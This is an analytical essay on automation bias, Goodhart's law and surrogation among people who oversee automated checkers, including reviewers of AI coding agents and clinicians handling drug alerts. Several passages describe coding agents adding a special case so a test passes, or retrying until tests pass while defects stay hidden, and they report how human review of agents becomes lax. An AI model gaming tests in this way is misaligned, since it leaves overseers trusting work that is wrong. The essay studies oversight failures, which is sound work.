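# How overseers learn to satisfy automated checkers instead of understanding failures

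## Automated checkers, the people who rely on them, and the claim to be tested

An automated checker is a tool that inspects work and returns a verdict or a warning. Test suites run a program and compare its behaviour with what was expected, while static analysers search code for suspicious patterns without running it. Hospital software warns a doctor who orders a drug that may not suit the patient. Autograders mark students' programs, and AI critics look for faults in the output of other AI models. A person, the overseer, still has to decide whether the work is acceptable, but often sees the checker's verdict first and sometimes sees little else. The worry is that overseers learn to satisfy the checker and stop finding out what went wrong.

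Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that programs on its own, submits a change to a billing program, and one of the program's tests fails. The reviewer can diagnose the failure by reading the test and tracing the wrong total back through the code, and discover that the agent rounds every line of an invoice when it should round only the sum. Or the reviewer can paste the error message back to the agent and ask for another attempt, repeating this until the test passes. The agent may end up moving the rounding step, or it may add a special case for the one invoice in the test. The test passes either way, just as it would if the reviewer had diagnosed the failure and had the rounding corrected.

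A pass signal is the checker's report that nothing is wrong. Understanding a failure means being able to say what caused it, predict when it will recur and repair it without the checker's help. Satisfying the checker means getting a pass signal without finding or repairing the cause of the failure.

Working developers describe the second route openly. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents and found that many treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. One said it was "easier to review test results" than to go through the code. Another would treat the source code as "a complete black box" if the tests captured everything the product's designers wanted. The researchers call such habits "necessary adaptations" to more output than anyone can read. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft,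 as do the researchers. The interviews establish that the habit exists, but they cover only present practice and so don't show whether it has grown.

### What a pass signal is worth

A checker can flag acceptable work (a false positive) or pass work that has a real fault (a false negative). Both errors turn up in the same test suites. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used set of programming tasks for AI models, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some had overly strict tests, which failed working solutions for not matching details that the instructions never mentioned. Others had tests that covered so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

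False negatives leave silent defects, which are faults in work that has passed every automated check the overseer can see. Their number depends heavily on who chose the tests. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) followed 893 runs of one coding model up to the first test of its own that passed. Even when the agent had run the right test file, 28% of its changes failed the hidden tests that decided the score. In *FeatureArc* (2026), where agents built software in stages, the agents' own test results were an even weaker signal. Work passed 52.9% of the hidden tests for the new feature when the agent's own tests were passing at the end, and 47.9% when they were failing.

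Asking an agent to try again until the tests pass raises the chance of accepting a wrong solution. Suppose the agent cannot solve the problem, and each wrong attempt has a one-in-ten chance of passing the tests. After one attempt, the chance of a false pass is 10%. After ten independent attempts, it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real attempts are not independent, because the agent reads the error message each time, which can lead it towards the true cause or towards a fix that only handles the particular case in the test.

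Tests also don't measure every aspect of quality. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes, nearly all by models from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers were strict, rejecting about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had accepted. Even after an adjustment for this, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written. METR calls a bad change that passes a false positive because it counts a pass as the positive result. Under the usual convention for alarms, which counts a warning as the positive result, it is a false negative. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) sensibly recommends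 treating a passing change as a hypothesis about correctness.

### Automation bias and scalable oversight

Automation bias is accepting an automated verdict instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the usual division of the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the device did not flag it. The reviewer who approves the special-cased invoice makes an error of omission. In the same literature, the opposite fault is called disuse, in which people ignore a device that is sometimes right because it has raised false alarms.

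Automation bias is well known, but how strongly it affects professionals is less clear. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work, whereas many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. The term "automation bias" also only describes the behaviour and does not explain its cause.

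The question has become more pressing because AI developers now depend on people in the reviewer's position. Scalable oversight is the set of methods for supervising AI systems whose output is too plentiful or too hard for unaided people to judge. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) framed the problem as making good use of limited human oversight in training. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) emphasized systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before that output exceeds what experts can understand.

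A critic model can point out possible faults to a human rater, who then gives the verdict, or an AI rater can judge every case and pass only the doubtful ones to people. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested the second arrangement on 1,918 AI-written sentences that needed fact-checking. The AI rater alone was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of human raters was right 80.6% of the time. When people took over the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%, because people were more accurate than the AI on those sentences. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same accept-or-escalate idea to agents that audit medical records, and looks for the cheapest policy that reaches a required reliability, counting human review as one of the costs.

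In either arrangement, the human verdict can be used to train, evaluate or approve a model. If the rater has only learned to agree with the critic, the verdict adds nothing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is given the answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which would remove the benefit of involving a person.

### The claim in testable form

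The claim is that with experience, overseers put more of their effort into getting a pass and less into understanding failures. To test this properly, researchers would follow the same people over months, on similar work and with an unchanged checker. For each failure, they would record how much time went into diagnosis (reading the code, reproducing the fault, tracing it back) and how much into resubmitting, rewording or silencing the warning. They would also have to ask the overseer what caused the failure, because an expert may recognise in a minute what took a novice an hour. The claim fails if the share of time spent on diagnosis stays the same or rises, or if it falls only because overseers diagnose failures faster while understanding them as well as before.

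Hardly anyone has run such a study, and the closest large data set gives mixed evidence. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared newer and more experienced users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Newer users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but people who gave up on the tool never reach 750 sessions, so part of the difference may reflect who kept using it.

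An interruption does not prove understanding either, because, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, intervention rates do not separate people who understand the code from people who react to each failure as it appears. Their measure, the number of human review comments per thousand lines in open-source AI projects, fell by roughly half between early 2024 and mid-2026. Over the same period the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code, so reviewers may be writing as many comments as before, spread over more code.

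### Four explanations of the same behaviour

An overseer who chases passes may be sensibly triaging a poor checker's warnings. If q is the share of warnings that are true, c the effort of investigating one, and L the harm from missing a true one, in the same units, then investigating is worthwhile only when qL is greater than c. If seven warnings in a hundred are true, investigating them all is worthwhile only when the harm from missing a true one is more than about fourteen times the effort of an investigation. If this is triage, the warnings people ignore should be mostly false, the ones they act on should be true much more often, and people should look more closely once the checker improves or the stakes rise. If people ignore true and false warnings at the same rate, or keep ignoring warnings after the false ones are gone, triage doesn't explain their behavior. Triage also need not feel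 like strain. A clinician in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that staff did not rely on the record system's ineffective alerts, "so there's no fatigue involved".

Habituation and overload both concern attention. Habituation is a weakening response to a signal that repeats often and seldom matters, while overload is having more to process than time or concentration allows. They are often grouped together as "alert fatigue", but Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguished between them in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. If habituation is the cause, the response to a new alert should start high and fall over the following months. If overload is the cause, acceptance should fall as the number of alerts, repeats and complicated patients rises, regardless of how new the alert is. Their records from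 112 clinicians fitted overload better, and the response to six new reminders did not decline over time. Evidence that people respond to a true warning the same way regardless of how many other warnings came before it would count against both explanations.

Surrogation, a term from accounting research, means treating a measure as if it were the goal it was meant to represent. Here, the overseer has come to think of passing the tests as what makes code correct, rather than saving effort or being tired. Surrogation is evident when an overseer with time to spare approves passing work despite plain evidence of a fault, or sees no reason to look into a failure once the test passes. Someone who aims for passing tests but can readily list what the tests leave out is not surrogating. The developer who wanted a black box is therefore a poor example, because they wanted it only if the tests really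 captured what the designers want. Experiments on surrogation mostly concern managers and performance targets, so applying the idea to code review is an inference.

The last explanation is that the overseer has lost the ability to diagnose failures. If so, their work should get worse once the checker is gone, and extra time, better pay or a warning about the stakes should not restore it. An overseer who diagnoses as well as ever when given a reason to has not lost the skill. Because anyone does worse without a useful tool, the overseer's unaided work has to be compared with their own earlier unaided work, or with the work of similar people who never had the tool. Skill loss also requires that the overseer once had the skill. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help came out worse at debugging,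 but those developers failed to gain a skill rather than losing one.

These explanations can all be true of one person, and one can lead to another. An overseer who sensibly stops investigating the failures a noisy checker reports also stops practising diagnosis. Two years later, the checker may be much more reliable, but the overseer may have become much worse at diagnosing failures. Their visible behaviour would be the same, but the reason for it would now be lost skill rather than triage.

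### Why high override rates settle nothing

An override is a clinician's decision to proceed with an order despite an alert. The closest equivalent in programming is a suppression, which tells a static analyser not to report a warning. Both are easy to count, and people often treat high counts as proof that users have stopped paying attention. The definition of alert fatigue sometimes assumes this. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, for example, treats alert fatigue as a single construct combining high override rates and the shift to shallower thinking that supposedly causes them. Under that definition, a high override rate can hardly be evidence against fatigue, even if every override was correct.

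Records from a Korean emergency department show why the override rate is a poor measure of how well doctors judge alerts. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewed 382 drug alerts, deliberately drawn from types that doctors often override. Doctors had overridden 92.9% of them, and the reviewers judged 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate. However, only 28 of the alerts were valid, so a doctor who dismissed every alert unread would have been right 92.7% of the time. The valid alerts are more informative, and doctors overrode 15 of those 28. Doctors did discriminate to some degree, since about 4% of the alerts they overrode were valid, compared with nearly half of the rest. The reviewers agreed only modestly on which responses were appropriate, so those judgements are uncertain.

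Approval rates also can't show whether people are checking carefully, but a planted fault can help test this. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so careful and careless users alike would approve nearly all of them, and users do reject 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request turned into a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, a decline that habituation or overload would produce and that is hard to explain as triage. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing such requests with an automated check. Testers also only had to read the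 command to see that they should refuse it, so the experiment measured whether people look, not whether they would have understood a subtler fault.

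## Why people start to work for the pass signal

A reviewer may work for passes because they earn credit, which economists have modelled, or because the reviewer has come to think of the pass as the goal, which accounting researchers have studied in experiments. Changing what earns credit should quickly change the behaviour of the first kind of reviewer but may have little effect on the second. Habituation differs from both, because a clinician can stop noticing alerts without gaining anything by it or believing anything false.

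### How credit for passes crowds out diagnosis

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. One of its examples is the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

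The same reasoning applies to a reviewer who divides time between getting failures to pass, which the employer can count, and diagnosing them, which the employer can't see. Suppose each minute spent on passes earns a reward α, in money, praise or freedom from a manager's questions, while a minute of diagnosis earns nothing. In the simplest version of the model, both kinds of work are equally tiring. The reviewer therefore gains by moving any minute from diagnosis to passes, and so spends no time on diagnosis, however small α is.

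If work without diagnosis is worthless to the employer, the best contract pays a fixed wage and offers no reward for passes. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved this for a homeowner who can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not their attention to detail. The proof assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without any reward and, up to that limit, don't mind how they divide it between tasks. Under that assumption, an employer who stops rewarding passes can simply ask for diagnosis. But a reviewer who finds diagnosis tedious would still avoid it on a fixed wage.

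When the two kinds of work are not perfect substitutes, the best reward for passes is

α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more work on passes and on diagnosis. C₁₂ measures how much work on one makes further work on the other harder for the reviewer, while C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each gets harder as the reviewer does more of it. The best reward for passes is smaller when the reviewer dislikes risk more (higher r) or the measure is noisier (higher σ²). If the two tasks draw on the same energy, C₁₂ is positive, and the best reward for passes shrinks as diagnosis becomes more valuable. If doing one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative, and rewarding passes encourages diagnosis too.

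For a programmer working without an agent, C₁₂ may well be negative over a year, because understanding the code also helps them get its tests to pass faster. A coding agent that can keep retrying weakens that link, since the reviewer no longer needs to understand the code to get a pass. This is inferred from the model, not measured.

Laboratory evidence supports the basic prediction only for some kinds of work. *Performance pay and multitasking in mission-oriented jobs* (Jones, Tonin and Vlassopoulos, 2018) varied both the pay and whether the work served a mission, as teaching and health care do. Performance pay raised effort on the rewarded part of the job and lowered it on the rest when the work had no mission, but changed little on either when it had one. Many reviewers care about the software or the patients they are responsible for, so credit for passes may tempt them less than the simplest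 version of the model implies.

### A reviewer with 60 minutes

A reviewer with an hour and a long queue of failures might need 10 minutes to patch each one, by sending the error message back to the agent until the test passes, or 40 minutes to diagnose it and have the cause repaired. In that hour, the reviewer could close 6 failures by patching or 1.5 by diagnosis, so a manager who counts closed failures would think patching was four times as productive.

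Diagnosing a failure takes 30 minutes longer than patching it. Suppose one patched failure in four comes back and needs a proper repair, while a diagnosed failure never does. Diagnosis then saves time overall only if the repair takes more than two hours, because a quarter of two hours is 30 minutes. If the original reviewer handles only one in ten of the returning failures and another team handles the rest, diagnosis saves that reviewer time only if the repair takes more than 20 hours. When a repair takes between two and 20 hours, patching therefore saves the reviewer time even though it takes the organisation more time overall.

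If the queue never empties, the reviewer also has to consider what else they could have done with those 30 minutes. Let v be the credit for closing a failure and k the later harm to the reviewer from each failure patched. An hour of patching is worth 6(v − k), and an hour of diagnosis is worth 1.5v. Diagnosis is worth more only when k is more than three-quarters of v. If k is zero, patching is worth more to the reviewer, however much it harms other people. Students who resubmit to an autograder until their work passes face a similar choice, although they bear much of the later harm themselves.

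These calculations assume that every failure has its own cause. If several failures share a cause, one diagnosis may close them all, and a 40-minute diagnosis takes less time than patching five or more failures separately. But the reviewer often can't tell how many failures share a cause until after the diagnosis.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered a worker who can either produce output now or look after an asset whose value is hard to measure. If the employer owns the asset, the best contract again pays a fixed wage, because any reward for output would lead the worker to neglect the asset. If the worker owns it, strong rewards for output do less damage, because the worker loses money by neglecting it. They pointed to hamburger chains, where franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus on sales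 or profit. This evidence is about contracts and doesn't directly show where anyone's attention went. Still, a maintainer who expects to look after a program for ten years has much more reason to diagnose its failures than a reviewer who will move to another project within months.

### Goodhart's law without any confusion

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the claim that a measure loses its value once people are under pressure to do well on it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* quotes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

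Retrying until the tests pass has this effect. Suppose an agent receives 100 tasks, solves 50 at the first attempt and can't solve the rest. Wrong attempts pass one time in ten, as before. With one attempt per task, about 55 changes pass, and 91% of those are correct. With up to ten independent attempts per task, about 83 pass, and 60% of those are correct. The pass rate rises by half, but the number of correct changes stays at 50.

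People who work for the pass signal can know exactly what they are doing. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her pupils the answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve her own rating. She can hardly have believed that this taught them anything. Strategic Finance's *let me explain!* distinguishes this kind of reporting distortion, in which people falsify the data, from operational distortion, in which they change their actual work to suit the measure. Its example of operational distortion is an IT help desk that counts closed tickets, where technicians pick the easy ones and leave difficult problems in the queue for weeks. Those technicians may also know that they are neglecting people who need help.

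Surrogation, by contrast, is a mistake in someone's thinking, and it can happen without any pressure on the measure. For example, a reviewer with no quota may forget that the billing tests never cover refunds, while the tests themselves remain as accurate as before. People who start out chasing a measure for the reward can also fall into surrogation if they come to believe in the measure.

### Experiments on mistaking the measure for the goal

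Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) named surrogation in *Lost in Translation*. In two experiments, they compared people whose pay depended on one measure of a strategic goal with people whose pay depended on several. They scored surrogation by whether participants chose as though the measure were the strategy, even when raising the measure worked against the strategy. Participants paid on a single measure showed more surrogation. The tendency continued after the pay ended, which suggests that self-interest was not the only cause.

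Their explanation is attribute substitution, an idea from psychology in which people faced with a hard question unknowingly answer an easier one. A manager who should be asking whether customers are satisfied asks whether the satisfaction score is high. The equivalent for a reviewer would be asking whether the tests pass instead of whether the change is right.

Jeremiah Bentley's 2019 chess experiment, described in Strategic Finance, separates distortion from surrogation most clearly. In each of three phases, experienced players looked at ten positions and bet on which side would win. They also saw the material count, a tally of the pieces left on the board. In some positions one side was ahead almost entirely on material, and in others almost entirely because its pieces were better placed. A chess engine rated the two kinds of advantage as nearly equal. In one pair of positions, for example,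 the engine scores were 4.34 and 4.36, but the material advantages were four and zero. Bentley measured bias as the average bet on the material positions minus the average bet on the others.

The players bet for themselves in the first and third phases. In the second, they bet for a boss, who divided a bonus among four of them and saw the material counts but never the boards. All of them wrote a few sentences explaining each bet, but only half knew that the boss would read the explanations. In the other half, bias rose in the second phase, when the boss was judging them, which is distortion. It stayed high in the third phase, when it could only lose them money, and Bentley counts this as surrogation. Players whose explanations reached the boss bet much as they had before.

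It is less certain whether those players had changed their minds about chess. They were experienced and must have known that position matters. After focusing on material for ten boards, they might have continued from habit, without any new belief. A later test, perhaps after a week, would help to distinguish habit from a change of belief.

The experiment in Akinyele (2019), *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, has a more serious problem of interpretation. In it, 80 online workers played the manager of a water treatment plant and chose among nine ways to cut costs. All nine were within the safety limits but could harm water quality. Half the workers received a fixed sum and half received 20% of the savings. The score was the number of the option chosen, from one to nine, and a higher score counted as more surrogation. The average was 4.56 with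 fixed pay and 6.98 with the bonus, a difference of about one standard deviation. But the bonus rewarded savings directly, so a worker who understood the danger to the water and wanted the money would have made the same choice as one who had forgotten the danger. The result therefore fits the multitask model at least as well as surrogation.

Akinyele also told half the workers that the city council was rigid and wanted the greatest savings regardless of the consultant's warnings, and the other half that it was flexible and would consider them. This made no significant difference (p = 0.345), but with 20 people in each combination of pay and council culture, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

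Surrogation may happen even when pay doesn't depend on the measure. In *Surrogation*, an experiment on measurement and mental effort, the presence of a measure was enough to lead managers to treat it as the goal. The experiment also supported the idea that keeping the measure and the goal separate takes more mental effort than confusing them. If so, overseers could start working for the pass signal even in a workplace that never counts passes, and tired or hurried overseers would be the most likely to do so.

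In *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, Black, Kirwan and colleagues (2024) scanned participants' brains as they considered phrases that named measures and phrases that named strategic goals. The difference in brain activity between the two resembled the difference between concrete and abstract words. More activity and slower responses were associated with less surrogation. The researchers take this as support for the view that thinking harder can reduce surrogation, but the association doesn't establish cause, since people who already understand the difference between a measure and a goal may have more to think about.

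The scans may also add less to the evidence from response times than they seem to. Brain cells that work for longer can produce the same signal as brain cells that work harder, as Mumford, Bissett and colleagues (2024) explain in *The response time paradox in functional magnetic resonance imaging analyses*. Unless an analysis allows for this, greater activity may be only another sign of a slower answer. There is a further problem if the link with surrogation rests on differences between individuals. The Association for Psychological Science's *Scanning the Brain to Predict Behavior, a Daunting 'Task' for MRI* reports an analysis of 56 earlier studies in which repeated scans failed, on average, to give the same readings for the same person. The comparison between measures and goals is more reliable because it is averaged over everyone.

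Other experiments tested conditions that might weaken the effect. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013) found less surrogation among people who helped choose the strategy. Deliberating about the strategy without choosing it did not reduce surrogation, which surprised the researchers. In *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023), a more flexible measurement system reduced surrogation when the business environment was changing quickly and investment decisions had opportunity costs.

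These experiments make it plausible that surrogation is real, but most of them test the first result under a new condition instead of repeating the experiment exactly. Tayler is also an author of the 2012, 2013 and 2024 papers, so they are not fully independent. A critique in MIT Sloan Management Review compares blaming metrics for bad strategy to blaming speedometers for drunk driving, and holds the leaders who choose and use the metrics responsible. The chess experiment partly supports this critique, because the same material count did no measurable harm when the boss was going to read the players' reasons. It also counts against the critique, because the bias in the other group persisted after the boss left.

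### Are reviewers like these managers?

The experiments used business decisions, bets and hypothetical companies, often with students or online workers standing in for managers. Professional reviewers know their subject better, have more to lose, and sometimes find out they were wrong when a defect they passed causes trouble. This should make surrogation rarer among them. But laboratory sessions are short, while a reviewer may see the same green mark thousands of times, which could make surrogation more common.

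Measures also differ in quality. *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (2026) warns that a doctor whose performance review depends on patients' ratings may spend more time on bedside manner and less on difficult clinical decisions, because patients can judge only bedside manner in the moment. A test suite's verdict is usually much closer to what the overseer wants, so treating a pass as the goal will do less harm in most cases. But it will also less often produce an embarrassing result that reminds the overseer that a pass isn't the goal, so the mistake could last longer. For AI-written work, the gap between passing tests and doing what the overseer wants is still considerable, as the hidden-test failures in *Done, But Still Working* showed.

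How a checker presents its result may matter as much as how accurate the result is. Higgins, Gillett and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy failure and poor measurement practices in psychological science*, argue that making a measure easier to read can make it less faithful to what it stands for. Their subject is psychological research, but the point also applies to a green mark that sums up several hundred tests, a style check and a security scan. Choi and colleagues (2012) found less surrogation when pay depended on several measures. A project that runs many checks may lose that protection if reviewers see only the combined mark, because they are then in effect working with one measure.

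The 2013 result may also apply here, though the inference is weaker. A programmer who decides what a feature should do and then writes tests for it has done something like choosing the strategy. A reviewer who receives both the code and the tests from an agent has chosen neither. Reading the agent's plan before approving it may be closer to the deliberation that had no detectable effect.

Bentley's design would work well for code review. Researchers could give experienced reviewers pairs of equally serious faults, one that makes a test fail and one that the tests miss, and compare how often the reviewers reject each. They could then add a bonus for passing changes, withdraw it, and test the reviewers again some weeks later. If reviewers accepted more of the hidden faults only while the bonus lasted, the incentive would be the cause. If they kept accepting them after the bonus ended, even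 though they could still find such faults when told to look, surrogation would be the better explanation.

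## Static analysis: how developers respond to automated warnings

Studies of static analysis, unlike most surrogation experiments, can draw on years of records of professional programmers reacting to a checker in their own work. A static analyser compares code with a list of rules. One common rule is that code which locks a shared resource must later unlock it. To check this, the analyser follows the possible paths through the code from each lock operation and warns if a path ends without an unlock.

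Some of those paths may never occur when the program runs. No method can determine for every program whether a given line will ever run, so an analyser sometimes has to guess. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, points out that a tool could find every bug by flagging every line, or avoid all false warnings by flagging none. Useful tools fall between these extremes, and *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) notes that an analyser that gives no warning in uncertain cases will usually miss more real faults.

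Other false warnings come from defects in the analyser. In *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) traced 51 false warnings in students' JavaScript to a single cause. The analyser mishandled two keywords and skipped some of the code around them.

### How a warning disappears

Suppose an analyser warns that a function catches every possible error when it should catch only those it can deal with. The developer can remove the warning in four ways. A repair involves finding out which errors occur and handling each one. A cosmetic edit might list so many error types that the function still catches nearly everything but no longer matches the rule. A suppression is quicker still and takes only a short comment beside the code. The developer can also change the configuration to switch the rule off for the whole project.

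Developers can also respond to a failed test by rerunning it instead of investigating, because some tests are flaky, meaning that they pass on some runs and fail on others although the code has not changed. Suppose 5% of changes contain a timing fault that makes a test fail on half its runs, and the test also fails on 5% of runs when the change is sound, perhaps because of a slow network. A change that passes the first time then has about a 3% chance of containing the fault. A change that fails once and passes on the rerun has a 22% chance, although both are marked as passing. If only one change in 200 had such a fault, the chance after a rerun would be under 3%, and rerunning would be much easier to defend. Whether a rerun is sensible therefore depends on how common real intermittent faults are, which the developer can learn only by investigating some of the failures.

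### Suppressions in open-source projects

Suppressions are easier to study than cosmetic edits because they stay visible in the code. Hu and colleagues found 7,357 of them in 46 popular Python projects that use the analyser Pylint, or about 1.1 per thousand lines. One project, Salt, had 3,200, and 14 had none. More than a third of the suppressions concerned conventions such as naming, about 10% concerned likely bugs, and 0.5% concerned security. The count leaves out warnings that developers switched off in configuration files, which 26 of the projects use.

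The researchers then examined ten of the projects in detail and found that suppressions generally accumulated. Buildbot, for example, went from none to 157. This fits the drift that the claim predicts, but the researchers tracked totals, which would rise as a project grew even if its developers' habits stayed the same. Sudden jumps mostly came from developers working through their warnings, fixing some and suppressing the rest, so a burst of suppressions can mean that developers have started looking at their warnings.

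Of the 1,873 suppressions in the latest versions of these ten projects, 952 (50.8%) suppressed nothing. The share ranged from 3 of 104 in one project to 136 of 138 in another. This can happen when a developer fixes the underlying problem and forgets to delete the comment. It also happened when Pylint renamed a rule, which left 99 suppressions pointing to the old name. These unused suppressions are poor evidence that developers ignore problems, but they suggest that few people go back to check old suppressions. Pylint lists useless suppressions only if someone turns that option on.

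Old suppressions can also hide new warnings. In 1,537 suppression histories, Hu and colleagues found 59 cases, which together hid at least 184 later warnings. In one test file, a suppression that originally covered three warnings later hid 56 more, all about a different part of the program. Six of the 59 had been useless for a time before they began to hide something new. In 36 cases, the person who edited the file when the new warnings arose was not the person who had added the suppression. The later developer may have seen a clean report only because someone else had suppressed warnings about older code.

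### Do most suppressions answer bad warnings?

Developers often defend suppressions on the grounds that the warnings were wrong or useless. Hu and colleagues looked into the reasons using code changes, messages from developers, and reports by students who had to justify every warning they left unfixed. They named false positives as the most common reason, at 34% overall. But the professional and student projects differ a great deal, as a recalculation from their counts shows:

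| Reason for leaving or suppressing a warning | Open-source Python (206 reasons) | Student Java and JavaScript (253 reasons) |
|---|---|---|
| The warning was false | 31% | 38% |
| A true warning had a misleading message | 6% | 8% |
| The analyser had unsuitable settings | 0% | 38% |
| A true warning concerned third-party code | 4% | 8% |
| The developer agreed with the warning but chose not to act | 49% | 9% |
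| Unknown | 11% | 0% |

The students mostly blamed the tool for the warnings they left unfixed, which is unsurprising because they had an incentive to fix everything except "truly unuseful" warnings. The professionals most often left warnings unfixed deliberately, usually to keep the project's own conventions. In 26 of the 206 cases, the fix seemed like too much work for too little benefit. Many of these reasons are the researchers' own interpretations of the code, since only 11 of the 35 developers they contacted replied.

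False positives were much rarer in *Quieting the Static*, where Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023) studied 1,425 Java projects that refer to the analysers FindBugs or SpotBugs. They classified 368 suppressions from configuration files and 340 from code, and counted only 5% and 4% respectively as false positives. Only 168 of the projects suppressed specific warnings in a configuration file, and 91 did so in the code. Developers of the other projects may have fixed the warnings or never read them.

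Most of the gap between the two studies comes from which warnings they count as false positives. Liargkovas and colleagues had a separate category for warnings where the analyser correctly detected a pattern that did not matter. Adding these to the false positives gives 45% for configuration files and 38% for code, much closer to Hu and colleagues' figures. Warnings about test code or automatically generated files also needed no action. Altogether, about 73% of the suppressions in configuration files and 66% of those in code were for warnings that required no change.

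The defence is therefore right about most suppressions, but between a quarter and a third hid problems that the analyser had correctly identified. Among the suppressions in code, 28% hid problems that the researchers thought were easy to fix. Triage can explain why someone leaves a minor fault that would take a week to repair, but it is a weaker explanation when the repair is quick, unless the fault is too trivial to justify even that.

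Better settings would prevent many useless warnings. In *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, Christakis and Bird (2016) surveyed 375 Microsoft developers, whose biggest complaint was that analysers had the wrong checks on by default. But in *How Developers Engage with Static Analysis Tools in Different Contexts*, Vassallo, Panichella and colleagues (2020) found that 56% of the developers they surveyed configured their tools only at the start of a project. Silencing a warning is usually quicker than deciding which rules the whole team should follow, even if it creates more work for the team in the end.

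### How true warnings come to look false

A correct warning can still give the developer almost no useful information. In *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013) interviewed 20 developers, 19 of whom felt that many tools gave too little information to judge what the problem was, why it mattered and what to do instead. One of them wanted to know what was wrong with how his code signalled errors, but the tool that warned him about it didn't explain. These developers wanted to understand the failure, but most also wanted suggested fixes, which can teach people about the problem or let them skip learning about it.

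In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, Bessey and colleagues (2010) recall how customers of Coverity, a company that sells a static analyser, responded to warnings they didn't understand. Some programmers rejected serious errors with confident but mistaken explanations. One insisted, wrongly, that the C language allows a program to write one position past the end of an array. More often, people simply labelled a report they didn't understand as a false positive. This made them trust the tool less, so they were quicker to dismiss the next complicated report. According to Bessey and colleagues, this cycle could start even if every warning was correct. The evidence is anecdotal, and Coverity had an interest in blaming its customers rather than its product, but Google later observed something similar under better conditions.

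*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) describes a check for a text-formatting function that accepted only one kind of placeholder. About once a week, someone reported the warning as a mistake because their code had as many placeholders as values. The warning was right every time, since these developers were using unsupported placeholders. When the team explained in the message that the function accepted only one kind, the reports stopped. A clearer message would probably have helped much less if the developers had stopped reading warnings out of habit or overload.

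Even developers who read warnings carefully may be poor judges of which kinds matter. Christakis and Bird classified 256 serious incidents in Microsoft's online services and found that 65% were reliability errors. When they asked developers what an analyser should look for, reliability came ninth out of 13 types of problem. The developers may have ranked it low because only 30% thought a tool could find such errors. Still, the ranking gives some reason to doubt that developers can triage warnings well.

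### When warnings arrive, and how many are false

Facebook first ran its analyser Infer every night and assigned developers 20 to 30 of the problems it found. They fixed almost none, even though the Infer team believed that fewer than 20% of the warnings were false. The team then began to post warnings during code review, when a developer has just written the code and is discussing it with colleagues. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* reports that developers then fixed over 70% of the problems, with the same analysis and the same rate of false positives.

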